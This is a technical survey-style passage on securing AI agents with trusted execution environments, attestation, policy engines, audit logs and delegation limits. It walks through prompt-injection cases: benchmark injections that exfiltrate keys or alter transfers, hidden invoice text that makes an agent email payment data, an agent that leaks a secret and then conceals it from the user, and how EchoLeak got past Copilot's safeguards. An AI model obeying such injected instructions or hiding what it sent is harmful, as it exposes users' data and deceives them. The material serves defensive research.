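1. As the VM starts, the trusted monitor records measurements of the platform's software, and the platform checks the GPU's attestation.
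2. On first use, the payroll officer's computer sends a nonce. It receives a hardware-signed report that covers the nonce, the GPU's evidence and a new public key. The two sides then agree on an encryption key.
3. When the application first runs, Omega measures the agent's code, its model and its policy, and keeps the results in protected memory.
4. For each request, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce in one report.

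The officer can then verify that a particular summary came from the expected agent and model, under the expected policy.

Bodea and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent, and about 0.2 for the input and output. The first three add up to 25.5 seconds. For *n* actions, the total times in seconds are therefore:

full attestation every time = *n* × (25.5 + 0.2)

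differential attestation = 25.5 + *n* × 0.2

| Actions | Full attestation every time | Differential attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7 seconds | 25.7 seconds |
| 10 | 257 seconds | 27.5 seconds |
| 100 | About 43 minutes | 45.5 seconds |

An agent that performs a single action gains nothing, and switching to a new model adds another 15.6 seconds. The stored measurements also identify only what Omega loaded, so they would not reveal that an attacker had since altered the agent in memory. The launch measurements discussed earlier have the same limitation.

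### Speed compared with containers and separate VMs

Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with three other setups, which ran each agent in its own container, ordinary VM, or confidential VM. Only Omega and the confidential VMs used the GPU's confidential mode. The agents ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The researchers left out two of its six websites because of technical problems.

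Omega took 5–20% less time per turn than separate confidential VMs. It took 7% more time than ordinary VMs on average and 36% more than containers. These figures exclude the time Omega spends calculating measurements for attestation, so Omega would compare less well on a short task on a newly started system.

Much of Omega's gain over confidential VMs comes from starting agents faster. A new confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start, and an ordinary VM took about 6.5 seconds. Omega started an agent in about 0.1 seconds because the VM around it was already running. This advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, and some tasks took as many as 31 turns.

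The researchers also measured the time to the first text token. The table gives it in milliseconds, with each figure rounded separately:

| Setup | Running the model | Passing on the request and returning the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 15.4 | 5.0 | 20.4 |
| Ordinary VMs | 16.1 | 6.5 | 22.7 |
| Separate confidential VMs | 26.1 | 5.7 | 31.8 |
| Omega | 28.7 | 2.7 | 31.3 |

The model step was slower in Omega than in the separate confidential VMs, but shared memory more than halved the time spent passing messages, so the total times were nearly equal. Omega took 54% longer than containers, a difference of only 11 milliseconds.

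For a company with many agents, memory may matter more. When agents were running but idle, Omega used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential VMs. AMD's hardware also limits a server to roughly 500 confidential VMs, while Omega can fit many agents into each one. A payroll department with two agents would benefit much less.

### What the attack tests measured

To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use MCP. They wrote five types of attack, each with 20 user prompts and a malicious instruction already in the agent's context. The agent ran GPT OSS 120B, an openly available OpenAI model, and could reach three servers with simulated tools. An attack succeeded if the agent called a forbidden tool or gave a permitted tool the wrong arguments.

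| Attack | Example of the injected instruction | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Email the contents of a file of API keys to the attacker | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated calls | Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resource | Read a file the agent was told not to open | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Show the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
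| Disrupted task | Add $1,000 to a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The first column of results shows that the instructions in the prompt gave little protection. The zeros in the second column are limited evidence, because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies that stopped them. The tests show that Omega can enforce a suitable rule, but not that a company would think of that rule before an attack.

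In the last scenario, the policy requires the user to confirm the transfer. An officer who approves fifty requests a day may not notice an extra $1,000. To make such reviews easier, *Mandato* shows the reviewer the clause that triggered the check next to the proposed call.

The researchers also measured how often the agent made the correct tool call for the user's task:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
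|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

Policy helped because the error message let the model try something else. Even so, GPT OSS recovered only about a third of its lost performance, and the 8B DeepSeek model about a sixth. An attacker can therefore still stop the agent from doing its job, even if the policy engine blocks all of the attacker's instructions.

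The published results do not include a test with the policy enabled and no attack, so they do not show how often the rules would block legitimate work. That rate matters to a company deciding how strict to make the rules.

Checking a call took about 40 milliseconds. The model took about 1.67 seconds to produce each request, so the check added less than 2.5%.

### The formal proof and the prototype

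Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to verify differential attestation. They assumed an attacker who can read, change and drop every message on the network, with any number of agents and protocol runs at once. Tamarin proved two properties:

- After a successful platform attestation, the user shares a secret key with a genuine Omega system, and the attacker does not know the key.
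- If the user accepts a report for a task, a genuine Omega system computed the result with the requested agent, model and policy, and the attacker knows neither the request nor the result.

The proof assumes that processor and GPU attestation works correctly and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that stores the agents. It also models platform attestation and task execution separately. The proof covers the protocol's design, so it would not reveal a bug in Omega's code or a badly written policy.

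The prototype also did not yet include isolation between privilege levels, an important part of the design. Bodea and colleagues ran the tests without it and without trusted boot, in which the monitor measures the software as it loads. They estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time of a task, so a large slowdown is unlikely. But the tests did not show that a compromised agent is unable to reach the policy engine, and keeping the two apart is the main reason to choose Omega over a check in the agent's own process.

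Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels (information leaks through indirect signals such as timing) and denial of service. It also does not cover tools that are compromised after Omega has checked them.

### Logs that reveal tampering

If something goes wrong in the March review, the company will want to know which calls the agent made and which rules allowed them. Omega records when each agent starts and stops, its tasks, its calls to models, tools and other agents, every policy decision, and the results. The orchestrator writes these entries in protected memory, where the agent cannot edit them.

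The log eventually has to go to a disk that the cloud operator controls. Omega encrypts each entry in a way that reveals any change. It also uses a trusted counter, like the one suggested earlier for the agent's notes, to expose missing entries or an old copy of the log. The operator can still delete the whole log, which would be obvious but would leave the company without its records.

Omega writes log entries in batches to save time, and Bodea and colleagues do not describe any rule that makes a call wait until its entry is safely stored. An operator who shut down the VM just after a call might therefore keep the last few entries from reaching the disk. This may be acceptable for ordinary reads, but a payment should wait until its entry is stored.

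When a task ends, Omega returns the result with the relevant part of the log, and attestation lets the user verify that both came from a genuine system. However, Otsuka and colleagues observe that an audit trail records what an agent did but cannot show that its intent was legitimate.

### Monitoring an agent that the host cannot read

Zero trust depends on monitoring. Under the last of NIST's seven tenets, a company collects as much information as possible about its systems and network traffic and uses it to improve security. Many security tools do this from the host, for example by scanning memory for malware. Once the compliance agent runs in a confidential VM, these tools get only ciphertext, which also hides any attacker inside the VM from them.

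Forough and colleagues list what the host's operator may still learn from patterns of activity, including which tool an agent called, how many rounds a task took, which agents communicated and how large a memory access was. These patterns can reveal a confidential investigation but are seldom enough to tell a normal database query from a harmful one.

The company therefore has to produce its monitoring data inside the TEE and decide who can read it. If it sends everything to the cloud's ordinary logging service, it gives the operator the records it used a TEE to protect. If it releases nothing, its security team can't detect an attack. It could divide access as follows:

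| Reader | What they receive | How it leaves the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Whether the VM is running, and encrypted log files | Through the host |
| Payroll officer | The log of her own task | With the result, over an encrypted connection |
| Company's security team | Time, destination, function and decision for each call, without its contents | Continuously, to a server the company controls |
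| Investigator or auditor | Full entries for one task | After two people approve release of the decryption key |

The security team could then notice a sudden run of refused calls and revoke the agent's access without reading any payments. The team may also want to know whether two calls sent the same data. A plain hash of the data could reveal salaries, because someone could hash every likely amount and look for a match. A hash that also depends on a secret key inside the TEE avoids this.

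Google Cloud's Confidential Space, which runs containers in confidential VMs, already restricts who can release logs. According to Google Cloud's *Launch policies*, a program's author chooses whether its output may go to the logging service always, never, or only in a debugging version, which is the default. The person who runs the program can request the logs only if the author's setting allows it. Google Cloud also advises logging as little as possible. Error messages need particular care because a failed query may print the record that caused the failure.

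### Recording data before releasing it

The division above relies on the company's software to release only what it should. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes a way for users to check this. Before a user's data leaves the TEE, the paper's system, CORDE, sends a record of the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a ledger in a second TEE. CORDE releases the data only after the ledger has permanently stored the record.

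The rule covers tool calls as well as logs. Users can read every record about their own data. The company that provides the AI service can read only the records of data sent to it, so it can't use the ledger to see what users sent elsewhere.

A dishonest provider could try running two genuine ledgers, both of which would pass attestation, and record its disclosures in one while showing users the other. CORDE prevents this by giving each ledger its own signing key. Before sending any data, the user checks which ledger key the AI service is tied to, and later accepts only records signed with that key.

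Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with a prompt injection. A user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent the secret, then replied to the user with only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the ledger contained the outgoing message, so the user could discover it. A second agent then examined the conversation inside the TEE and gave the provider a report that explained the cause without including the secret. CORDE also recorded this report before releasing it.

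The company could monitor the compliance agent in the same way, by analysing the full logs inside the TEE and releasing only alerts and short reports. Shiina and colleagues cite OpenAI's Private Safety Processing as a related approach, in which an automated review discloses only a limited set of predefined safety signals. In their tests, recording each disclosure added only 0.44% to the time taken by tasks with frequent calls to outside services.

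CORDE depends on somebody reading the records, and a payroll officer is unlikely to read thousands of them. It also assumes that the provider will avoid misconduct that users could detect. A provider could still hide information in an innocent-looking message, and a user who read the record might not notice it.

The operator can also interfere with monitoring without reading anything, since the TEE's reports have to cross the operator's network. If the operator blocks them, the security team may assume there was nothing to report. The TEE should therefore number its reports and send one at regular intervals even when nothing has happened. If the reports stop, the company can refuse to renew the agent's credentials until reporting resumes.

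## Carrying trust across several agents and outside tools

Suppose the payroll officer asks the compliance agent to check three March payments to contractors against their invoices. The compliance agent doesn't have the invoices, so it asks the document agent, which another company runs. The document agent then queries an outside invoice archive through MCP. The request has now made three hops, and each leaves something unproven:

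| Hop | What identity proves | What attestation proves | What neither proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer to compliance agent | Who sent the request and which agent received it | The agent runs the company's code in a genuine TEE | The agent understood the request correctly |
| Compliance agent to document agent | Which agent asked and which one answered | Each agent runs the code the other expects | The message matches the officer's request |
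| Document agent to archive | Who owns the archive | Which software the archive runs, if it has a TEE | The invoices are genuine, and the request called for this query |

Suppose the archive also has a function that emails a contractor to ask for a corrected invoice. The document agent can't read one of the three invoices, so it uses this function. Every credential is valid and every measurement matches, but the email reveals to the contractor that somebody is reviewing the payment, which the officer never asked for. Her intent reaches each agent only as text, which the agent can change or misread. According to Forough and colleagues, no standard mechanism proves that a tool's final action stayed within what the user authorised.

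### Why trust does not pass along the chain

Even if the compliance agent has verified the document agent, and the document agent has verified the archive, the compliance agent has no good reason to trust the archive, because the two agents may have different standards. The document agent mostly fetches public brochures, so it may accept any archive with a valid web certificate, while the payroll company may require a TEE for anything involving its contractors.

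The compliance agent may also be unable to tell what the document agent checked. Attestation identifies the document agent's code, and a reviewer could confirm that this code verifies archives. But if the agent downloads its list of acceptable archives after launch, the launch measurement wouldn't cover that list.

The delays from reusing attestation results also add up along the chain. If each agent reuses results for 60 minutes, the compliance agent may rely on a result for the archive that is almost two hours old.

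The compliance agent could instead appraise the archive's evidence itself, by sending a nonce through the document agent and receiving the evidence in return. This evidence must also cover the connection between the document agent and the archive, or the relay attacks described earlier would work here. Alternatively, the company could authorise the document agent to appraise archives on its behalf, under rules that the document agent's measurement covers.

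The two agents also need to verify each other, because one sends contractor details and the other sends back invoices. *MAGE* (2020) notes that ordinary remote attestation works in only one direction. Building each agent's expected measurement into the other is circular, because adding the document agent's hash to the compliance agent changes the compliance agent's own hash, which the document agent needs to contain. *MAGE* proposes a way for a group of enclaves to attest one another without a trusted third party. If the two companies can agree on a verifier, it is simpler to store both measurements with it instead of in the programs.

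### Narrowing permission at each hop

The company can't prove that every agent understood the officer, but it can limit what each one is able to do. Otsuka and colleagues give the rule that each hop must narrow the set of permitted actions and never widen it. Writing *P* for the permissions each party has for this task:

*P*(archive call) ⊆ *P*(document agent) ⊆ *P*(compliance agent) ⊆ *P*(officer)

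For the three invoices, the permissions might be:

| Holder | Permission | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Review all payments in her division | While she has the job |
| Compliance agent | Read one department's March payments and their invoices | 15 minutes |
| Document agent | Read three listed invoices | 5 minutes |
| Archive call | Read one of those invoices | One use |

The document agent can no longer email the contractor, because it has permission only to read.

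To enforce this, each agent can return to the company's authorisation server, which issues a narrower token for the next hop. The company can then refuse or log every step, but the work stops if the server is down. Alternatively, each agent can sign a narrower permission for the next agent's key, so that the archive can check the signatures back to the company without contacting the server. These permissions are harder to revoke, as any signed token is.

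Sometimes an agent needs more permission than it has. For example, if an invoice refers to a credit note, the document agent may need to read that too. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, lets an agent ask for more permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that, under version 1.0.0, the agent can pause and send a request for authorisation back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. The company should therefore turn the officer's approval into a new permission for that credit note only.

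Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations, so companies that want to work together have to agree on a format first.

### What combined attestation would contain

Current attestation systems mostly let one verifier check one TEE. Forough and colleagues call the missing extension compound attestation, and say that no TEE architecture supports it natively. A workable version could have each component sign a record of its hop:

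record(*n*) = sign(hash of record(*n* − 1), request ID, attestation result, nonce and time, permission, hash of the message)

The officer's computer would sign the first record, which would include a hash of her request combined with a random number, so that the archive could not guess the request from the hash. Each later component would sign with the key in its own attestation evidence. Leaving out any part would allow a different failure:

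| Part of the record | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Attestation result | An unverified program could handle the request |
| Hash of the previous record | An attacker could remove a hop or change the order |
| Nonce and time | An attacker could reuse evidence from before a component changed |
| Request ID | Genuine records from another review could pass as part of this one |
| Permission | An agent could give the next one more access than it had |
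| Hash of the message | The evidence could accompany a different query |

The company should apply its age limit to each attestation result, not to their average. If the limit is 10 minutes and the results for the two agents and the archive are 2, 8 and 40 minutes old, the chain fails because the archive's result is too old. If the archive has no TEE, its record should state this, because omitting the result could make the chain look fully attested.

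These records would help an investigator find the hop where the task changed, but they would not prove that the officer wanted a particular query. Forough and colleagues say nobody has yet proposed a complete method that also covers revocation and efficient verification. Each proposal below addresses only part of the chain.

### AttestMCP and the link to a tool

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server declares its own capabilities, and MCP has no way to verify them. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies this as one of three weaknesses in the December 2024 specification. The second is "sampling", which lets a server request text from the agent's LLM and insert a message that looks as if the user wrote it. The third is that replies from all connected servers enter the same context window, so one malicious server can influence calls to the others.

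AttestMCP, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, gives each server a signed certificate that lists its capabilities, which platform vendors such as Anthropic would issue. Every message carries a timestamp, a nonce and a code computed with a secret key, and the agent's software rejects messages that are repeated or more than 30 seconds old. AttestMCP labels sampling requests with the server they came from and requires the user's approval before data from one server can reach another.

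Maloyan and Namiot tested 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers, using three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Tools called without MCP | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document or record | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool replies | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
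| Misuse of sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The improvement may come with a larger loss in completed tasks than the overall figure suggests. In a separate comparison, when users had to approve transfers between servers, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.4% of its tasks. Blocking all such transfers reduced successful attacks to 8.7%, but the agent completed only 61.8% of its tasks. AttestMCP requires user approval by default, yet its reported success rate for attacks between servers is 8.7%, the same as for a complete block. A complete block would also prevent the compliance agent from sending a payment from the database to the fraud-scoring tool, which is part of its job.

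The results also assume that users read each approval request carefully, and the researchers did not test AttestMCP against attackers who adapt to it. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

AttestMCP uses certificates that identify a server's owner and permitted capabilities. Despite its name, it does not use remote attestation, so it provides no hardware evidence of the code the server runs. Whoever operates the machine could copy the server's secret key and use it to send valid messages. Forough and colleagues suggest combining AttestMCP with a TEE on the server, but note that there is no standard way to do this.

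*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each server publish an attestation document at a fixed web address and that the agent's host program check the document before connecting. Public MCP servers don't yet publish these documents, so the proposal lets a company sign its own statement about a server in the meantime.

### OPAQUE's Confidential MCP

The vendor OPAQUE (2026) announced Confidential MCP on 23 June 2026, calling it the first MCP implementation to combine verifiable governance with confidential computing. According to the company, it enforces policy in hardware and produces evidence that outsiders can verify for every tool call. OPAQUE says the standard and implementation are open source, and that the wider product works with confidential computing from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

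These are the vendor's claims, and the announcement includes no test results or threat model. "Enforced in hardware" probably means the hardware protects the software that enforces the policy, as in Omega, since a processor cannot itself determine whether an agent may read an invoice. A signed receipt could show that the document agent queried the archive under a particular policy, but if the archive runs elsewhere without a TEE, the receipt would not show what the archive did with the query.

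### CAEC and memory shared between agents

Two confidential VMs on the same machine normally exchange data through memory that the hypervisor can read, so they have to encrypt every message. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, let Arm CCA realms share memory that the hypervisor cannot read. If both agents ran in realms on one machine, they would set up the shared memory as follows:

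1. The compliance agent's realm sets aside part of its protected memory.
2. Arm's trusted firmware gives each realm a unique identifier and includes it in the attestation evidence.
3. Each realm's owner verifies the other realm and passes its identifier to their own.
4. The compliance agent's realm offers the memory to the document agent's identifier, with permission to read or to read and write.
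5. The document agent's realm accepts, and the firmware connects the memory only if each realm has named the other.

The hypervisor can't replace the document agent with a malicious realm after step 3, because the new realm would get a different identifier.

Sharing memory this way used 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting messages with OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and the advantage grew with message size. Letting two or three realms share one language model reduced total memory use by 16.6–44.4%. For agents that exchange short messages, the memory saving probably matters more than the saved cycles, because encrypting a short message takes very little time compared with running the model.

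No commercial hardware supported Arm CCA at the time of these tests, so the researchers used Arm's emulator to check that CAEC worked and measured its speed on a small development board without CCA's isolation hardware. Its speed may differ on hardware that supports CCA.

CAEC wouldn't work on the AMD servers in the running example, because SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table allows only one owner for each private page. Abdollahi and colleagues think Intel TDX could support a similar design if Intel changed its trusted software module. Neither version would help with an archive on another machine.

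Realms can also separate the parts of a single agent. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, 2026) reports that running an agent's components in separate Arm confidential VMs took less than 5.15% longer than running them as ordinary processes.

### BlockA2A and a shared record of messages

When agents belong to different companies, each company may reject the other's logs in a dispute. *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite. Agents prove their identity with decentralised identifiers, which do not depend on one central authority. The ledger stores hashes of the records of tasks, inputs and results, so that anyone can detect later changes to those records. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, enforce access rules and can revoke a compromised agent's permissions.

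Zou and colleagues implemented the design for A2A. They report that it defended against several types of attack, including malicious prompts and message tampering, and that most of its critical security operations took less than a second. They describe the work as a position paper under active development, so these results are preliminary.

In a dispute about the email to the contractor, both companies could check the same record of the document agent's call. Like any audit trail, though, that record wouldn't show whether the agent's intent was legitimate.

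*AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for agents, argues that looking up identifiers on a blockchain is too slow and unreliable for agents that delegate frequently. It adds that an identifier proves control of a key but gives others no reason to trust the key's holder. *InterSAGE* (2026), a newer protocol from the BlockA2A researchers, drops the blockchain. It still aims for a tamper-evident record but uses general cryptographic methods, partly so that it can run on networks without an outside connection.

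### Evidence from different processor makers

The compliance agent may run on an AMD processor and the document agent on an Intel one. Their attestation evidence has different formats, so a verifier normally needs separate software for each. *TrustMee* (2026) has each TEE supply the code needed to verify its own evidence. It reports low overhead for an implementation built for Trustee, the verification software described earlier, with support for SEV-SNP and TDX.

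An untrustworthy machine could supply code that approves anything, so the verifier must first confirm that the code comes from a trusted source. TrustMee would make both agents easier to check, but the separate results would not show that both agents handled the same request.

### How much of the chain existing systems cover

Forough and colleagues compared seven systems against nine security goals. Three protect only the language model and its users' prompts. TEESlice puts the most sensitive parts of a model in a TEE, CMIF processes prompts in a TEE on the user's side before sending them to a GPU server, and TEEChat runs a chat model in a confidential VM. The other four also deal with tools or communication between agents.

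| Goal | TEESlice | CMIF | TEEChat | Omega | AttestMCP | CAEC | BlockA2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep inputs secret | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep the model secret | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Run the intended code | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep memory secret | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | No | Yes | No |
| Protect tool calls from changes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
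| Authenticate messages | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Trace where results came from | No | No | No | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Reject stale evidence and results | No | No | No | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Resist side channels | No | Partial | Partial | Partial | No | No | No |

No system fully covers freshness or side channels. Omega has the broadest coverage and fully meets five of the nine goals, but Forough and colleagues say it doesn't completely solve the problem of tracing results through long delegation chains.

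The survey may rate AttestMCP and BlockA2A too generously. It lists both as using TEEs, but AttestMCP relies on ordinary certificates, and the identity, ledger and smart-contract layers that Zou and colleagues describe for BlockA2A don't include a TEE. The survey's "yes" for AttestMCP on message authentication is therefore doubtful if the cloud operator is the adversary.

A company also can't simply install several of these systems together to fill the gaps, because Omega uses AMD's privilege levels while CAEC needs Arm's realms. Forough and colleagues conclude that no broadly established framework yet protects an agent system from end to end.

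### When the tool has no TEE

The archive will probably run on ordinary servers, where its operator can read every query and change every reply. The company can still reduce the damage this could cause.

The document agent should first authenticate the archive by checking its certificate, and the archive should check the agent's token. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a remote MCP server needs the same authentication, access control and secure connections as any other web service. A local MCP server avoids the network, but running one inside the agent's confidential VM adds its code to the software the company must trust. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of 127 installation guides for MCP servers told users to run code directly from GitHub without checking that it was unaltered.

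The company should also review the archive's tool descriptions, because an agent treats them as trusted context when it decides what to send (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). The company could approve a description once, store its hash and block the tool if the text changes. It could also turn off sampling and any prompts the server supplies, since fetching an invoice requires neither.

Next, the agents should send each tool only what it needs:

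| Task | Data sent | Data kept inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an invoice | Invoice number | Bank details and the reason for the review |
| Compare the invoice with the payment | None | Both amounts |
| Score a payment for fraud | Amount, country and a random reference for the payee | Name and other payments |

Even an invoice number reveals to the archive which contractor is under review. The document agent could hide this by fetching every invoice for the month, but that would require much broader permission. For most reviews, keeping the permission narrow is probably more important than hiding the contractor's identity.

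Finally, the company should limit what a reply can do. Ordinary code, not the LLM, can extract the invoice's number, date and amount and reject anything in the wrong format. The policy engine can prevent a reply from adding a new tool or destination. These checks won't catch a false amount in the correct format. Before a large payment, the compliance agent should therefore compare the invoice with a separate record, such as the signed contract, and refer any difference to the officer.

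## When a correctly identified and protected agent is hijacked

Suppose the company lets the compliance agent email contractors on an approved list so it can ask about errors in their invoices. One contractor submits an invoice with text that is invisible on the page but readable by software. The text is an instruction to email the contractor details of all the department's March payments, supposedly to reconcile the account. The document agent fetches the invoice, the compliance agent's LLM follows the instruction, and the contractor receives everyone's payment details.

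The contractor didn't have to steal a credential, change any code or read protected memory:

| Step | Why the existing checks pass | Narrower rule that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The document agent fetches the invoice | Its token covers this invoice | None, because the task requires the invoice |
| The LLM reads the hidden text | The launch measurement still matches, and memory stays encrypted | Give the LLM only the invoice's number, date and amount |
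| The agent reads the department's March payments | The token covers one department's payments for March | Limit the token to the three payments under review, which shrinks the leak |
| The agent emails the payments | The function and the recipient are on the policy's lists | Let an email include only the recipient's own payment |
| The email leaves the VM | It travels over an encrypted connection to the company's own mail server | Hold any email that contains payment data until the officer approves it |

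The TEE still keeps the payments secret from the cloud operator, but Forough and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from leaking them through its outputs and tool calls.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. They called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how it worked in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved this email along with internal documents. Its answer included a link to an outside image, with confidential data in the image's web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without a click.

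Three safeguards failed. A classifier that looked for injected instructions missed the email because it was worded as a request to a person. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed links written in one format. The third safeguard allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from any address. For the payroll company, approving a destination that can forward data elsewhere would be little better than approving every destination.

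Zero trust would not have blocked Copilot's access to the files, since the employee was allowed to read them. A TEE would not have helped either, because the data left through Copilot's own answer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft's score is higher because it counts effects beyond Copilot and some ability to alter data. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral still call it the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft from an AI system in production. It shows that such attacks are feasible, but not how common they are.

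A related attack, ShadowLeak, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send data from a user's inbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the request carrying the data came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its own computers. A company that uses a hosted agent therefore needs records from the point where the agent's traffic leaves the provider's servers.

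### AEGIS and behavioural attestation

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose checking what an agent does as well as who it is. Their system, AEGIS, comes from Texas Tech University and NVIDIA. They designed it for research supercomputers, where many users share storage and machines. It works as follows:

1. Before a job starts, AEGIS turns the agent's task into a signed profile of limits on files, network addresses, outgoing data, tools, running time and contact with other agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have an LLM infer it from the task.
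2. A monitor on each machine records the agent's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a server or start another program.
3. Every second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for files that one agent writes and another soon reads.
4. If the agent has broken a limit, AEGIS slows the job, revokes its access to files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials, depending on the severity.

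Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. It differs from remote attestation because ordinary software, not a TEE, produces the evidence.

They tested one attack from each of four classes:

| Attack class | How it works | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | The attacker hides an instruction in a data file that the agent reads | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | Another user's job leaves an instruction in a common temporary folder | 50 bytes |
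| Supply chain | A compromised tool returns an instruction with its results | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated agents | One hijacked agent stores data where a second can collect it and send it out | 503 bytes |

On a real server, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay was half the reporting interval because the researchers started each attack halfway through one. Reporting every 100 milliseconds cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds but raised the verifier's processor use from 0.04% to 0.44%. Recording the system calls adds more overhead. In stress tests that only opened or read files, opening took 24% longer and reading took 28% longer.

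The amounts of stolen data were small because of the attacks tested, not because AEGIS limits them. Even 50 bytes can hold a 32-byte encryption key. Over a connection that carries 10 megabytes a second, an attacker could send 5 megabytes in half a second, far more than the records of one department's monthly payments.

Li and colleagues simulated only four attacks, removing one mechanism at a time. They report that the constraints alone detected three attacks (75%), and that adding signatures, which are patterns taken from known injections, raised this to all four. Removing the limits on data volume, the checks on sensitive files or the comparison between agents also let one attack through each time. A minimal policy that covered only file paths detected none. Detecting all four attacks relied on signatures, which Li and colleagues criticise elsewhere in the paper because attackers can disguise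 a known pattern.

The test of legitimate work was small too, with 42 actions across six workflows, and AEGIS raised no false alarms. If those actions were independent and typical, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an agent that performed 1,000 actions a day would trigger about 70 false alarms a day.

AEGIS might not have caught the contractor's attack, because the compliance agent is allowed to read the database and connect to the mail server. The monitor can record the destination and the number of bytes, but it can't read the encrypted contents. Forty payments fit in a few kilobytes, so only a very tight limit on outgoing data would reveal the theft. Li and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as strong as the profile. AEGIS is therefore better suited to catching an agent that accesses unusual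 files or servers than one that misuses its normal tools.

### Moving the monitor inside the confidential VM

AEGIS assumes that the defender controls the host, including its operating system, the monitor and the job scheduler, whereas confidential computing assumes that the host is hostile. If the payroll company ran AEGIS on the host of its rented server, the cloud operator could switch off the monitor or forge its reports. The monitor also couldn't record the agent's system calls, because the operating system inside the confidential VM handles them.

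The company would therefore have to put the monitor inside the VM, include it in the launch measurement and send its reports to a verifier that the company runs. It would also need a different way to stop the agent, because a hostile operator could ignore a request to suspend the VM. Revoking the agent's tokens and refusing to renew them would work, since both happen on the company's own servers.

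Li and colleagues did not test such an arrangement. It should work against an injection that only makes the LLM misuse its tools. But an attacker who took over the VM's operating system could disable the monitor. Moving the monitor to a higher privilege level, where Omega puts its policy engine, would protect its memory, but the monitor would probably still depend on the operating system to report the calls.

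### Proof that a safety check ran

In Proof-of-Guardrail, Jin and colleagues' system, the TEE signs a report containing the measurement of an open-source safety filter and a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. Anyone with the filter's code can check that this version ran before the response went out. In tests, verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with altered filter code, all 100 with altered evidence and all 100 with an altered response.

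The proof doesn't show that the filter works well. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe content, and found that it caught only 54% of unsafe examples. Of the examples it flagged, 59% were unsafe. The proof would be equally valid for the 46% it missed. Publishing the filter also lets a dishonest developer practise getting harmful responses past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as evidence of safety, and suggest that users insist on filters that independent researchers have tested.

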